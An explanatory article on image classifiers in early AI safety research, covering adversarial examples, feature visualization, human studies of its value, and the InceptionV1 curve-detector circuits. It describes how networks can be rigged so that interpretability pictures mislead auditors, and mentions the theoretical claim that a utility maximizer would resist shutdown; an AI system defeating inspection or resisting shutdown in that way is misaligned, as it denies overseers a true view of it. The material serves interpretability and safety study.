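# Image classifiers in early AI safety research: interpretability, robustness and what language models inherited

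## What is an image classifier, and why study one?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, which might include "panda", "washer" and "scuba diver". Since the early 2010s the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from behaving in ways their designers did not intend. Between about 2015 and 2020, much of the field's thinking concerned agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Image classifiers are not agents, but some safety researchers spent years tracing the computation inside them, and others tried to stop people from fooling them with doctored pictures.

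### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into a much shorter one, with one score per label.

The function consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes some numbers $x_i$ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero:

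$$a = \max\left(0, \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. The cut-off at zero is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum, so the extra layers would add nothing.

A neuron connected to every number in a 200 × 200 colour picture needs 120,000 weights, and a layer needs many neurons. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes for Stanford's CS231n, explains how convolutional networks use fewer weights. Each neuron covers only a small patch of the picture, such as 5 by 5 pixels, through all three colours, so it has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and a bias. This set of weights is called a filter. The network uses the same filter to compute a weighted sum at every position, on the assumption that a detector for a horizontal edge is as useful in one corner as in another. The network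 that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 has 290,400 neurons in its first layer. That layer would have 105,705,600 parameters if each neuron had separate weights, but sharing weights reduces the number to 34,944.

The activations of one filter at all its positions make up a channel. A layer with twelve filters has twelve channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all twelve as input, so it can combine an edge in one channel with a blotch of colour in another. Pooling steps between some layers shrink the grid. Deep layers have few positions, each covering a large part of the picture, and many channels.

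The final layer puts out one raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, called a logit. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A label's probability can rise without its logit rising, which matters for anyone studying the network. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on how a Google classifier builds up its response to an image, treats the logit as the evidence for a label and the probability as the result of comparing that evidence with the evidence for other labels. The easiest way to raise the probability of "panda" is often to lower the logits of the other labels, which reveals little about how the network recognizes pandas.

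### Training, and a gradient with two uses

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that image; one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The weights start out random. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which $L$ changes as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step $\eta$ against its entry,

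$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

and then repeats this with the next batch of images, many thousands of times. Nobody specifies that the network should detect edges or fur. Whatever detectors it ends up with are there because they lowered the loss.

Once training is over the weights stay fixed, and the same calculus works in the other direction. Hold the weights still, let the picture vary, and ask how a score changes as each pixel value changes. That is the gradient with respect to the input. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech's *CS 4803 / 7643*, a course on deep learning, write it as a straight-line approximation near a given picture $x_0$:

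$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + w_c \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad w_c = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the raw score for label $c$, and a large entry in $w_c$ marks a pixel that strongly affects that score. Plotting the size of the entries as an image gives a rough map of which pixels mattered.

The gradient also shows how to change the picture. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, a 2017 OpenAI blog post, illustrates this with a photograph of an airplane. Changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability of "cat" makes the classifier label the image a cat. Researchers trying to understand these networks also use the gradient for feature visualization, which means making images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. This method usually starts from random noise instead of a photograph, and its target is often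 a neuron in the middle of the network instead of a label.

### The datasets and InceptionV1

Three image datasets come up often. MNIST is a large set of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and is the usual choice for testing an idea with little compute. CIFAR-10 is harder. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. ImageNet is far bigger, with 14,197,122 labelled images by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

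The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a network "trained on ImageNet" has usually been trained on the 2012 contest subset, which has 1,000 categories. They are an odd selection, with 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced connections neuron by neuron through a classifier trained on ImageNet and found many neurons for dog-related features, including heads. This probably reflects the list of labels more than anything about vision.

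The classifier they took apart was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) won the 2014 ImageNet contest with it and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and returns 1,000 scores. It has 22 layers with weights, and the layer-by-layer counts in the paper add up to about 6.8 million parameters. Most of the network is a stack of nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters side by side and joins their output channels, so the next layer can use both fine and coarse detail. From bottom to top, the grid shrinks from 112 × 112 positions to 7 × 7 while the number of channels rises from 64 to 1,024.

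The contest scored entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the network's five highest-scoring labels. The winning error of 6.67% came from combining the predictions of seven networks on 144 crops of each image. People later studied the inner workings of a single network, which had an error of 10.07% when given one crop per image.

### Classifiers, agents and utility

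A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action. The environment (a game, a simulated robot, a real room) changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole run, usually written $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Training can therefore favour an action that reduces the reward now if it makes a larger reward possible forty steps later.

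An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs a score for each possible label. Its answer does not affect which photograph it sees next, its loss is computed separately for each image, and it does not accumulate reward. If it labels a washing machine as a safe, the error has no further effect unless someone has connected the output to a machine that acts on it.

Image classifiers differ from agents more in how people train and use the network than in the network itself. An agent that plays a video game from the screen also has to turn pixels into scores, but for moves instead of labels, so its network can be much the same as a classifier's. It can also have the same weaknesses. OpenAI described experiments in which changes to the screen too faint for a person to notice made a Pong-playing agent move its paddle down when it should have moved up.

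The utility-maximizer framing is more abstract than the reinforcement-learning agent, and is used to reason about AI systems far more capable than those of the day. It treats the system as an agent with a fixed goal, written as a utility function $U$ that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and supposes that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, $a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$. Some conclusions follow without any knowledge of how the system works internally. Such an agent has reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. If $U$ leaves out something people care about, the agent will give that thing up entirely for a small gain elsewhere. The framing is attractive because it yields predictions about systems nobody has built, and because, on the standard theory, an agent whose choices fit no utility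 function makes choices that conflict with one another. But since it starts by assuming a finished maximizer, it gives little help in finding out whether a particular trained network resembles one, what that network represents, or how it goes wrong.

The same 2017 post offers a small piece of evidence about how far this picture dominated. In it, OpenAI remarked that when people think about AI safety, they usually think about "sophisticated reinforcement learning agents" much more intelligent than humans. The remark does not mention utility functions, and a researcher can study training by reward without believing that the finished system maximizes utility.

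### Why classifiers were convenient

Some of the reasons for choosing classifiers were practical. InceptionV1's trained weights were public, so different groups could study the same network years apart. For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses a copy of the network in a newer programming library. The researchers checked the copy against the original from the circuits work and found small differences in one normalization step. These differences changed the network's behaviour significantly until the researchers fixed them.

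The network was also small enough for researchers to try to understand all of it. Distill, the online journal that published the circuits articles, put InceptionV1 at around 10,000 unique neurons, "a scale that a group effort could attack". That figure must count each filter once, regardless of how many positions it covers, because the first layer alone puts out 112 × 112 × 64, or about 800,000, activations. Szegedy and colleagues also estimated that a few high-end graphics processors could train such a network within a week.

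Experiments on a classifier need only a folder of pictures, whereas experiments on an agent need an environment that somebody has to build and run. A classifier's mistakes are also often obvious to people with no training. If it labels a panda a gibbon, anyone can see the error. But some mistakes are harder to spot. ImageNet has separate labels for the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which Szegedy and colleagues print side by side to show how hard the distinction is, and most people could not say whether a network had labelled one of these dogs correctly.

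Image classifiers also had a less practical appeal. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah pointed out that people can train a network to classify images, even though no one knows how to write a program that does so directly. The network's weights contain a working method that nobody designed. Olah thought the question of how the network does it was "crying out to be answered".

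That question is the subject of interpretability, the study of how a trained network gets from its input to its output, in terms that a person can follow and check. For example, Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each activate strongly on a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The researchers could tell how one of these neurons detects curves from its weights, because the positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layers below lay along the shape of a curve.

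A classifier is robust if it gives correct outputs even when its input changes in ways that should make no difference, including changes an adversary has chosen to cause an error. In the standard example of a failure, an attacker adds a small, carefully calculated perturbation to the panda photograph and the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal this kind of failure, since the 10.07% error rate is an average over photographs that nobody chose to cause errors. OpenAI observed that a defence has to produce good outputs for every possible input. Even CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image and 256 possible values for each, has roughly $10^{7398}$ possible inputs, of which the test set contains 10,000.

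Research on image classifiers raises two questions for the history of AI safety. The first is whether the utility-maximizer framing alone guided safety researchers, given that some of them spent years studying networks that had no goals and took no actions. The second is how much of what people learned from networks that label photographs was useful for language models, which take in and produce text and now make up most of the systems the field studies.

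## How does feature visualization work?

If a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects floppy ears, feature visualization should produce a picture full of floppy ears. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and over the next eight years many groups tried to make the pictures legible. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reviewed these efforts, added their own technique, and provided a picture for every channel of InceptionV1.

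### Choosing a target and climbing towards it

The procedure needs a target, a function $f(x)$ that takes an image $x$ and returns the number to push up. The target can be one neuron's activation. More often it is the average activation of a channel over its whole grid of $H \times W$ positions:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{p,q} a_{p,q,z}(x)$$

Here $a_{p,q,z}$ is the activation of channel $z$ at row $p$ and column $q$. Every position counts equally, so an image that repeats a pattern across the frame scores well, and many published pictures show such repetition.

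A target can also be a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of channels. For instance, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produces a black-and-white mosaic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single neurons did. They wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", a problem researchers faced again with language models.

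From random noise, the optimizer repeats one step:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The plus sign makes this gradient ascent, whereas training uses gradient descent. The update relies on changing pixel values by small amounts, which isn't possible with words. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which gives the update in this form, notes that the problem is non-convex. It has many peaks, and the ascent ends at a nearby one that may not be the highest.

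A simpler way to learn what a neuron detects is to look at the training photographs that activate it most. But a neuron that detects dogs' eyes will have whole dog faces among its top photographs, because the eyes rarely appear without the face, so the photographs don't show which of the two it detects. An optimizer adds a face only if the face itself raises the activation. Proponents therefore argued that optimization separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely tends to accompany the cause, a claim researchers later tested in experiments with people.

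### Why the plain version gives noise, and three repairs

Using gradient ascent alone to find an image that maximizes a neuron's activation produces static and fine repeating patterns. The image activates the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognizable, and tuning the step size does not help. These patterns seem closely related to the adversarial panda image, since in both cases many tiny pixel changes that follow the gradient add up to a large change in the network's response.

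Part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink their grids. Pooling steps and filters that skip positions give some pixels more influence than their neighbours. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, which the optimizer adds to the image at every step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim this was the whole explanation.

One formula covers most of the repairs that people have tried:

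$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\big[f(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x) \Big)$$

$\tau$ is a small random change to the image, such as a shift or a rotation, drawn from a set $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such changes. $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With no random changes and $\lambda = 0$, the formula reduces to the plain version.

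The penalty usually targets high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes from pixel to pixel. A common choice is total variation, which in its squared form is

$$R(x) = \sum_{p,q} (x_{p+1,q} - x_{p,q})^2 + (x_{p,q+1} - x_{p,q})^2$$

Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels discourages static but has almost no effect on smooth areas, such as a patch of sky. Blurring the image slightly after each step has much the same effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, because an edge is an abrupt change too. A bilateral filter, which blurs flat areas but preserves strong edges, does a little better.

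The random changes fix a different problem, which is noise patterns that activate the neuron only when they line up exactly with the pixel grid and the checkerboard beneath it. Shifting the image by a few pixels removes most of their effect, whereas a curve or an ear still activates the neuron. An image can therefore score well on the average over $\tau$ only if it contains something that keeps activating the neuron when moved. The optimizer approximates this average by drawing one random change per step over thousands of steps.

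The Fourier parameterization leaves the objective alone and changes the coordinates in which the optimizer moves. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow shifts of brightness across the whole frame to patterns that flip at every pixel. The optimizer adjusts one number $z_\omega$ for each frequency $\omega$, and the program multiplies it by a fixed scale $s_\omega$, large for slow waves and small for fast ones, before adding the waves up into pixels. Let $u_\omega = s_\omega z_\omega$ be the strength of a wave in the finished image. By the chain rule, a plain gradient step on $z_\omega$ changes that strength by

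$$\Delta u_\omega = \eta \, s_\omega^2 \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_\omega}$$

Given equal gradients, a wave with scale 0.1 grows a hundred times more slowly than one with scale 1. The 2017 recipe uses an optimizer called Adam, which evens out step sizes, so the gap there is probably closer to tenfold. The program treats colour similarly, measuring how red, green and blue rise and fall together in the training photographs and removing that correlation.

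This change of coordinates doesn't rule out any images, and the best-scoring images stay the same. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently favors them. The change does produce better pictures in fewer steps, but nobody was sure why. It might only speed up an optimization that would eventually reach the same result, or it might lead to different local maxima. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found evidence for both. Pictures made without it kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, but it still reduced fine patterns when all other regularization was turned off.

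Their standard recipe ran for 2,560 steps in these coordinates. At each step the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it randomly by up to 16, rescaled it by at most 5%, rotated it by at most 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. The recipe had no penalty term, so only the random changes and the coordinates regularized most of the published pictures.

A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, can generate. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator. Designers always have to choose how tightly to constrain the search, because an unconstrained search produces noisy images that strongly activate the network, while limiting it to real photographs brings back the accidental correlations.

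### One picture is not enough

A clear picture can still give the wrong idea of what a neuron detects. For example, the optimized picture for one channel in a middle layer of InceptionV1 shows a pair of eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert checked whether a neuron responds to more than one thing by optimizing several images at once and rewarding them for differing from one another.

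Their measure of difference comes from artistic style transfer, the technique that repaints a photograph in the manner of Van Gogh. For image $a$ they computed a table $G_a$ (a Gram matrix) whose entry $(i,j)$ multiplies the activations of channels $i$ and $j$ at each position and adds up the products. The table records which channels are active together and discards where, which makes it a rough summary of texture. To compare two images, they wrote each table out as one long list and scaled it to length one, which gives $g_a$ for image $a$. The product $g_a \cdot g_b$, known as the cosine similarity, is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and smaller when they differ. The diversity term adds up these products and reverses the sign:

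$$D_{\text{div}} = - \sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

With this term added to the objective, some pictures for the dog channel had no eyes and one had upward curves. The channel seemed to respond to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, and one that activated the channel showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

The diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and can divide images in unnatural ways, mixing footballs with golf balls where a person would want one picture of each. It also revealed channels that don't fit any single description, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they became a central problem for everyone who tried to interpret a network neuron by neuron.

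### From DeepDream to activation atlases

The 2017 recipe grew out of DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented on Google's research blog in 2015. DeepDream also uses gradient ascent on an image, but its target is less specific: the sum of the squared activations of an entire layer. The derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$, so the gradient pushes hardest on neurons that are already active. This exaggerates whatever the layer faintly responds to, so a cloud that looks slightly like a dog can turn into one. The images are striking but reveal little about any particular neuron.

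Pictures of single neurons have the opposite limitation, because they show what a network can detect and leave out which detections mattered for a given answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined them with attribution, the estimation of how much each part of a network contributed to an output. They used a simple estimate, multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the score of label $c$ rises with it:

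$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i}$$

Given a photograph of a Labrador, their interface lists the most important channels in a layer, shows each channel's picture instead of its index number, and marks where in the photograph it was active. A user can see that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the label "Labrador retriever" and then trace which channels in the layer below fed that detector. Hundreds of channels are too many to read, so the interface can also merge channels that act together into a few groups, which apply only to that photograph.

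The attribution is a linear approximation. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought it was sound between neighbouring layers, where the relation is nearly linear, but acknowledged that many attribution methods of the time were unreliable.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped a whole layer using a million ImageNet photographs instead of one. They ran each photograph through InceptionV1 and listed every channel's activation at one random position. The UMAP algorithm arranged the million lists on a flat surface, with similar lists close together. The researchers laid a grid over the surface, averaged the lists in each cell and made a picture for each average. In one middle layer, animal heads shade into fur, then legs on various kinds of ground, then beaches and open water.

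The atlas let the researchers predict mistakes the network would make. On a map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like the red stitching of a baseball. Apparently one detector responded to both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink gums. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended label about 40% of the time, and about half the time when the researchers could choose the best size and corner.

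Optimized adversarial patches work far more reliably than the ones people designed by hand after looking at pictures of a network's insides. Still, the hand-designed patches showed that people had learned something true from the pictures about how the network would behave. The atlases also had limits. They showed only activations that occurred in the sampled photographs, they depended on the layout algorithm's settings, and they didn't link a region in one layer's map to its counterpart in the next.

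### Do the pictures help people predict a network?

A successful demonstration doesn't show how often the pictures help, or whether something easier to produce would work as well. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested both questions with people. Participants saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it least, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the 2017 method, and in others they were photographs from ImageNet.

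In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references (± 4 points) and 92% of the time with photographs (± 2 points). People with no references did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

A second experiment, with 23 people, tested whether the set-up had put synthetic images at a disadvantage. Experts did no better than lay people. With a single reference image, participants still did better with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%). In the first experiment, results for hand-picked and random channels did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that hand-picking had made the method look better.

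Photographs may have had an advantage because the participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues defended the test on the grounds that people want to know how a network behaves on natural images. They also pointed out that proponents of synthetic images had presented their freedom from natural images as a benefit. This defense seems fair, but a participant can sometimes succeed by matching the general look of two photographs without working out what the channel detects.

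In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a greyish square of 90 × 90 pixels. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that still activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that the channel detected dogs' eyes would choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

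The experiment tested 323 online participants and, for comparison, two of the researchers. The online participants were right about 68% of the time with synthetic references, 66% or 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture, and 60% with no references. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Always choosing the copy whose main object remains visible, without considering the channel, scores about 63%. The two researchers beat the online participants by no more than 6 percentage points, so inattention does not explain the low scores.

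This is the more damaging result, because the main reason for making synthetic images was to isolate causes. It should be read with some caution, since a large fixed square often hides more than the relevant feature, and results varied a good deal by channel, with some easy and most near chance. But the experiment gives no support to the idea that an optimized image shows people causes that a set of photographs would hide.

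Newer methods try to make the pictures more natural. *VITAL* (2025) describes one that steers the optimization with statistics from real images, and reports a study of it with 58 participants. In one task, participants judged how well the picture for an inner neuron matched photographs that strongly activate that neuron. The new method's median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods. A method could improve a lot on this measure without better helping people predict the neuron's behaviour, which is what Borowski and Zimmermann measured.

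### Networks that mislead on purpose, and ordinary ones

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, took up a different worry, that the picture might have nothing to do with what the neuron does on photographs. They first built networks in which this was certainly so. Take a final-layer neuron $F$ that responds to feathers and another, $D$, that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualization. That distinction is easy to learn, because a visualization starts as noise and never looks much like a photograph on the way. Then wire up three more neurons, with $k$ a very large constant:

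$$B = \max(0, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0, F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

$E = 1$ on a photograph, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$, the feather response. $E = 0$ during visualization, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Visualizing $A$ therefore produces a doughnut, although $A$ responds only to feathers on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualization show the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a hand-made filter.

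They also fooled feature visualization on ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, without a detector like $E$. The synthetic images it produces activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added filters with a bias so negative that they output zero for every natural image and activated only in that extreme range. Feature visualization then produced nearly identical pictures for all 512 channels of one layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

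Feature visualizations are only misleading in this way if somebody tampers with the network, which Geirhos and colleagues said may rarely be plausible. The possibility still matters for auditing, because a company that wanted to hide something from a regulator could in principle pass an inspection that relied on these visualizations.

"Don't Trust Your Eyes" included a sanity check for ordinary networks. If a picture made for "cat" explains how InceptionV1 processes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. The paper measured this overlap with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that the neurons activated by a synthetic cat resembled those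 activated by real cats about as little as a pizza photograph's would. It rose only in the last third. The check covered only pictures for final-layer labels, because the final layer is the only one where researchers know for certain what a neuron stands for. It did not test pictures of early and middle neurons, on which most interpretability work relied.

Geirhos and colleagues end the paper with a proof about how well a neuron's extreme images can predict its other activations. Suppose a person knows the images that activate a neuron most and least, along with both activations, and wants to predict the activation $f(x)$ for a new image. Guessing the midpoint every time gives an error of at most half the range, $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method and any neuron there is another possible neuron, with the same extreme images and activations,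 on which the method is wrong by at least that much. This holds for neural networks in general, even those trained in the usual way to minimize error on a dataset. A better guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

The theorem shows that a neuron's peak response places almost no limit on its responses to other inputs. It does not show that the neurons of InceptionV1 respond to other inputs in ways their peaks would not suggest. Researchers have to check this for each neuron by testing it on photographs and examining its weights.

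### Pictures as hypotheses

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and in the dog-fur case they used photographs to check what the pictures suggested. The trust section of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* lists the checks behind the claim that many InceptionV1 neurons are meaningful. The researchers made the pictures without generator networks, so that whatever appeared in them came from the neuron. They looked at photographs from across each neuron's full range of activations and used the diversity term to look for other meanings. They also held that a neuron that sometimes misfires can still be worth treating as a detector.

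On this view, a visualization suggests a hypothesis that other evidence must confirm. The baseball was one such hypothesis, and researchers tested it by pasting patches into thousands of photographs. Researchers also tested the hypothesis that some InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, partly by examining the network's weights. Geirhos and colleagues, who are critics of feature visualization, give nearly the same advice. They recommend using visualizations for exploration but never for confirmation, and always combining them with other methods.

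The human studies weaken part of this defence. If photographs suggest hypotheses at least as well as synthetic images do, and faster, a researcher could start with photographs. Synthetic images would still be useful for cases that photographs cannot cover, such as a mixture of neurons that no picture in the dataset activates together. A dishonest developer could also mislead researchers who rely on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues noted that other researchers have shown how to manipulate a network so that the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly are misleading too.

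## What did the circuits work find in a vision network?

Researchers can check what a synthetic image suggests about a neuron by reading the weights that feed into it. Chris Olah started doing this with InceptionV1 in 2018, and a small team at OpenAI extended the work to thousands of neurons. From 2020, Distill published the results as a series of short articles called the Circuits thread, with a warning to treat them as "early stage exploratory research".

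In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the series in March 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and the weights between them. Most interpretability research instead looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

### The three claims in "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer. If $a$ is the list of a layer's activations, a feature is another list $v$ of the same length, and its strength on a given image is $v \cdot a$. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. If $W$ holds the weights from one layer to the next, the connection from feature $v$ in the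 lower layer to feature $u$ in the upper one is

$$u^\top W v$$

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In a convolutional network, each connection has one weight for each relative position, so it forms a small grid that researchers can plot.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The evidence for the three claims about networks was uneven. The team had detailed case studies of features and a general impression from inspecting thousands of neurons, but only a handful of worked examples of circuits. They said they had only "anecdotal" evidence for universality, the claim that features recur across networks. They added that circuits research could continue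 if universality turned out to be false, but that researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models instead of building up general knowledge.

Even the claim about features was controversial. Many researchers assumed that readable neurons existed, while others thought that image classifiers relied mostly on texture, or that seemingly readable neurons were unimportant or misread. Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors as their main test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or faces, which many people doubted.

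### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The curve detectors are ten neurons in layer 3b, the second Inception module. Feature visualization of these neurons reliably produces curves, even with the diversity term added.

The researchers looked most closely at neuron 379, one of the ten. Its average value before the cut-off at zero is about −200, and it activates in only 11% of cases. They sampled photographs from its whole range. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images with no arc. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

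One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The categories separated cleanly by activation, and strong activations almost always meant a curve. But strong activations are very rare, and across the dataset most images with a curve seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves in photographs. They argued that counting images was the wrong measure, since a neuron affects later layers only when it activates. An activation $a$ that occurs with frequency $p(a)$ contributes $a \, p(a)$ to the neuron's average output, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

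The researchers still considered the neuron a curve detector at 55%, because they thought the rest was labelling error and noise. To support this, they looked at which neurons in the layer below had caused each activation. Before the cut-off the neuron's value is a weighted sum, so each lower neuron contributes its activation times its weight. Pictures made from these contributions showed faint curves in many images that the labeller had marked as unrelated. The check is not fully independent, because many of the lower neurons detect lines and curves themselves, and a picture made from them is likely to contain some.

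The tests that varied the input directly are more convincing. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of the ten neurons, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron with the neighbouring orientation rose. Each neuron's activation, plotted against angle, forms a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and the bumps follow one another around the circle with some gaps.

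The researchers also drew curves by computer, which let them set the orientation and radius exactly. Some of these drawings activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and even slightly to a straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius. A tight curve activates a neuron over a wider range of orientations than a shallow one, because it turns through more directions along its length. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference. To test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the detectors as well as a curve, they drew angles and gradually rounded the corners. Activation rose as the corners became rounder.

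In the same drawings, changes in radius or orientation too small for a person to notice could move the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers saw this fragility in other groups of neurons, starting in the second layer. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning on ordinary images even though its activation is easy to disturb.

Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to activate and that any other cause must be rare or weak, though they did not claim to have ruled out a rare second meaning. Three of their seven arguments that the neurons detect curves came from the weights: how earlier neurons produce the response, how later neurons use it (in detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces), and whether a person could write the same circuit by hand.

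### How the weights build a curve

Each curve detector in 3b takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in 3a, the layer below, through 5 × 5 grids of weights. Write $e_\phi$ for the activation of the early detector with orientation $\phi$ and $c_\theta$ for that of the later detector with orientation $\theta$. At position $p$ in the image,

$$c_\theta(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{\phi} \sum_{d} W_{\theta\phi}(d)\, e_\phi(p + d) + \text{other inputs}\Big)$$

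where $d$ runs over the 25 positions in the grid. When $\phi$ is close to $\theta$, the positive weights lie along an arc with the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are near zero or negative. The later neuron therefore activates strongly when early detectors find short pieces of curve all along the arc, each pointing the right way. When $\phi$ is opposite to $\theta$, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the other way suppresses the neuron. At intermediate angles, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two orientations agree better.

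The network computes these grids in two steps with a cut-off at zero in between, but the researchers' calculation multiplied the steps together as if the cut-off were absent. They also did not understand the role of the many small weights that connect other neurons to each detector.

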